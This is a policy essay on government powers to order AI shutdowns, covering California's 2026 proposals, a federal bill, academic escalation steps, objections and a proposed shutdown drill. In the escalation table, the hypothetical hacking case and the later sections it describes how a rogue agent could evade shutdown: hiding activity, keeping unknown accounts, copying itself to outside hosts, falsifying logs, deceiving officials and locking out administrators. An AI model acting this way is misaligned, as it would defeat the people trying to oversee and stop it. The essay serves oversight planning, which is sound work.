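Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order gives nobody the power to shut down a model and contains no triggers or penalties, despite the publicity about a kill switch. It instructed a state agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The agency had to consider, among other ideas, a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent verification organisation checking "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works. This proposal goes further on testing than the federal bill does.

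The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state could use this power if a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large AI systems would also have to show that they can shut down their models.

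A demonstration is better evidence than a written assurance, but a company could schedule it for a quiet time when its best engineers are on hand. Repeated checks by an outsider would be harder to prepare for if some were unannounced. Neither the demonstration nor the checks would test the state's part, such as whether an official could decide at night which company to call, and the governor's announcement does not mention exercises for officials.

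The outsiders also need to be independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they get more work. The recommendations would have California license auditors and consider letting officials assign them, which would help drills as much as audits. This will take time, because the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for approving verification organisations.

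It is also unclear what would count as an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post, criticizes both California's proposal and the SAFE AI Act for this. The Act, which three members of Congress outlined on 19 November, would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A drill based on that wording would be hard to grade, as would a drill of OpenAI's fast track.

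Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Who would have to carry out the order

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state authorities could currently cut the power to a rogue AI system both quickly and legally. They describe six steps of increasing severity, with different people responsible for almost every step. The last column of the table is inferred from earlier cases.

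| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail | What a rehearsal could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Developer or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Whether staff notice a planted fault |
| Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts nobody knows about | Whether staff find a planted account |
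| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other companies' computers | Whether staff can list every outside host |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Whether anyone answers at night |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet and network companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | Whether lawyers agree on which law applies |
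| Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers abroad | How long the generators can run |

Data centres have backup power for power cuts, which also makes them harder to shut down deliberately. In two recent events, data centres kept running after losing their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues therefore consider cutting grid power a weak backstop, and expect that the government would usually have to go to court if the companies did not act voluntarily.

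In one hypothetical case, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, creates accounts for itself and sends the firm false logs. The model's developer cannot stop it because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. The AI Kill Switch Act might not help either, because the firm probably earns too little to be covered and an order to the developer would go to a company that has no access to the agent.

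The steps are also likely to fail together, because a capable AI system could falsify the logs that monitoring depends on, mislead the people who would order a shutdown, and use stolen credentials to interfere with the computers that carry it out. In a drill, organisers could give players a false log and see whether anybody checks it against records the AI system cannot reach, as NORAD's officers checked their screens against the sensors.

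Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has drawn up questions that an order must answer. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, list them as follows:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that would stop it?
- Who controls the means to take that action, and how can officials contact them?
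- How will anyone check that it worked?

An official could find out in advance whom to contact at most large developers and data centres. Finding the source of an incident is much harder to prepare for. In July, Hugging Face called in the police without knowing whose agents had attacked it, so even an official with full legal power to stop the agents would not have known whom to send the order to.

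The right action also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that blocking one internet address or restricting access to the model may be enough against a criminal using a commercial model. Stopping an escaped agent may require several companies to act together. There is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), because powerful AI systems run across many computers. OpenAI told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would act faster than any official could, but a shutdown triggered by a false alarm would also take effect before anyone could question it.

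### The case against a shutdown power

A broad shutdown could do more harm than the incident. Cutting the power to one chip might affect a single customer, but cutting it to a data centre could also stop unrelated services. RAND's players faced this problem when they asked for a way to switch off only the riskiest machines. Under the federal bill, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and could require companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. These measures might not work if they haven't been tested. For example, a company that has never moved a hospital to an older model doesn't know whether the hospital's software will still run.

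A government could also misuse the power, for example to punish a company that had criticised it. The triggers in the federal bill are broad enough to make this a serious concern. AI systems often do things their developers did not intend, and an official determined to find an unintended goal could probably find one in any large company's logs. The bill provides for a report to Congress and court review, but it exempts the company's nonpublic information from public records laws, so outsiders might never see the evidence behind an order.

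This risk would remain even without the new power, because officials may use another law. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models because of their advanced hacking abilities. A specific power with written triggers, a right of appeal and regular practice would be easier to supervise than improvised use of another law. This supports creating a narrow power, but it does little to justify triggers as broad as those in the bill.

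The switch could itself be a target, since anyone who gained control of it could stop services that many people rely on. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), makes an extreme version of this kind of objection. It opens with a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. A switch that ran through those servers would then be useless. Organisers could test for this weakness by disabling the usual administrator accounts before a drill.

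The most basic objection is that the agent may already be running somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can copy itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could run in many more places, which are smaller and harder to find. Shutdown orders are therefore most useful against a moderately dangerous system on computers that officials can identify. Rehearsals can make the order faster, so it works in slightly more cases.

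### Duties that already exist

Existing laws deal mainly with reporting. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's recommendations would shorten the 15 days to 48 hours. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit. Neither law requires companies or officials to hold emergency exercises.

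The difference would have mattered in July. Suppose the clock had started on 5 July, when OpenAI's staff opened a security incident. A 48-hour limit would have expired on 7 July, the day the hacking tests restarted, and a 72-hour limit on 8 July, both before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, a day after OpenAI began to stop the test. OpenAI probably did not have to report the events of 5 July at all. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists, among the changes under consideration, a broader definition that would cover the Hugging Face attack.

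Even a 48-hour deadline would be too slow to start an emergency response. American nuclear plants, by comparison, have 15 minutes to notify the authorities. A report filed within 48 hours could still help officials prevent a repeat if somebody reads it promptly. Sending a report marked as a test, like the one suggested for CISA, could check whether somebody does.

The European Union already has a power close to a shutdown order. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for initial incident reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The code calls for security testing but not for exercises of the whole emergency response.

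China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Of these examples, it comes closest to making exercises compulsory, because it requires governments and businesses to hold emergency drills. But it is a general law that also covers floods and epidemics, so a city could meet its duty to hold drills without rehearsing an AI incident.

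### Rehearsing one order

A government agency and a company could rehearse a shutdown order without waiting for a new law. In the design below, the AI company from the invented overnight case agrees in writing to let the agency test it on one night in a three-month period. The order has no legal force, and the company obeys it because it has agreed to.

The target is an experimental model that only the company's own staff use. Forty copies are running, 36 on the company's computers and four in a rented data centre. The organisers secretly start two more copies that are missing from the company's records, because in July OpenAI overlooked one version of its model for several days. The time limits are invented, and anyone running the exercise should set their own beforehand so that nobody can argue afterwards about what counted as a pass.

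| Step | What happens | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a false alarm | At 3 a.m. the agency's duty officer receives two reports, one of a planted escape and one of an ordinary software fault | The officer tells them apart within 30 minutes, using at least one record that the AI system could not have altered |
| Make contact | The officer calls the company and the data centre, whose usual contacts are unavailable | Within 15 minutes, somebody at each who can stop the model confirms the message |
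| Establish authority | A lawyer drafts the order and the usual decision-maker's deputy signs it | Within 60 minutes, the order names the legal basis, the evidence, the model, the narrowest action that would work and the way to appeal |
| Find out who depends on it | During the same hour, the company lists who would lose service if the model were public, and one volunteer customer tries its backup on a test system | The list is complete and the backup works |
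| Stop the model | Staff shut down the experimental copies | All 42 stop within 30 minutes, and the public service works normally throughout |
| Verify the shutdown | An independent inspector searches for surviving copies | No copy or credential still works, and the weights and logs are safe |
| Restart | A named manager reviews the evidence and decides | The manager records why a restart is safe, the 40 listed copies run with new credentials, and everyone who received the order receives the cancellation |

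If the steps with time limits run one after another and each takes its full limit, the model stops after 30 + 15 + 60 + 30 = 135 minutes. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. Counting from the alert, the model would have stopped at 14:18, 25 minutes before the secrets were read. If the agency had taken 90 minutes to sign the order and the other steps had taken their full limits, the agents would have read the secrets before the model stopped.

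Establishing authority is the step most likely to fail today, because a lawyer may well find that no law clearly permits the order. The agency can learn this in a tabletop exercise before it runs a live drill. The organisers could then give the lawyer the text of the federal bill and continue as if it had passed. If the lawyer can't decide whether the planted escape counts as structured testing, the bill's drafters would need to rewrite that passage.

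The live shutdown needs the most protection. Engineers should test the restart on one copy beforehand, since Google once found during a test that its method for undoing the change did not work. Every message should carry an exercise label, and the supervisors on both sides should know the date. A controller should watch the public service and end the exercise if the service's error rate doubles for more than two minutes. The exercise also stops if a real incident begins.

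To verify the shutdown, inspectors should search all the servers for the model's activity rather than rely on random checks. If one copy survives among 1,000 servers, an inspector who checks 200 at random has only a 20% chance of finding it. The drill also tests the company's own search by seeing whether it finds the two unlisted copies.

In this design, the company cooperates throughout, but governments want the power mainly for companies that refuse. The organisers could rehearse a refusal in a tabletop exercise the next morning. The company's lawyer rejects the order, and the agency's lawyers name the court they would ask, say what evidence they would present and decide who would deliver the judge's order to the data centre. They pass if they produce a usable draft application within two hours and reach the court's after-hours contact by phone, although no exercise can show whether a judge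 would grant the application.
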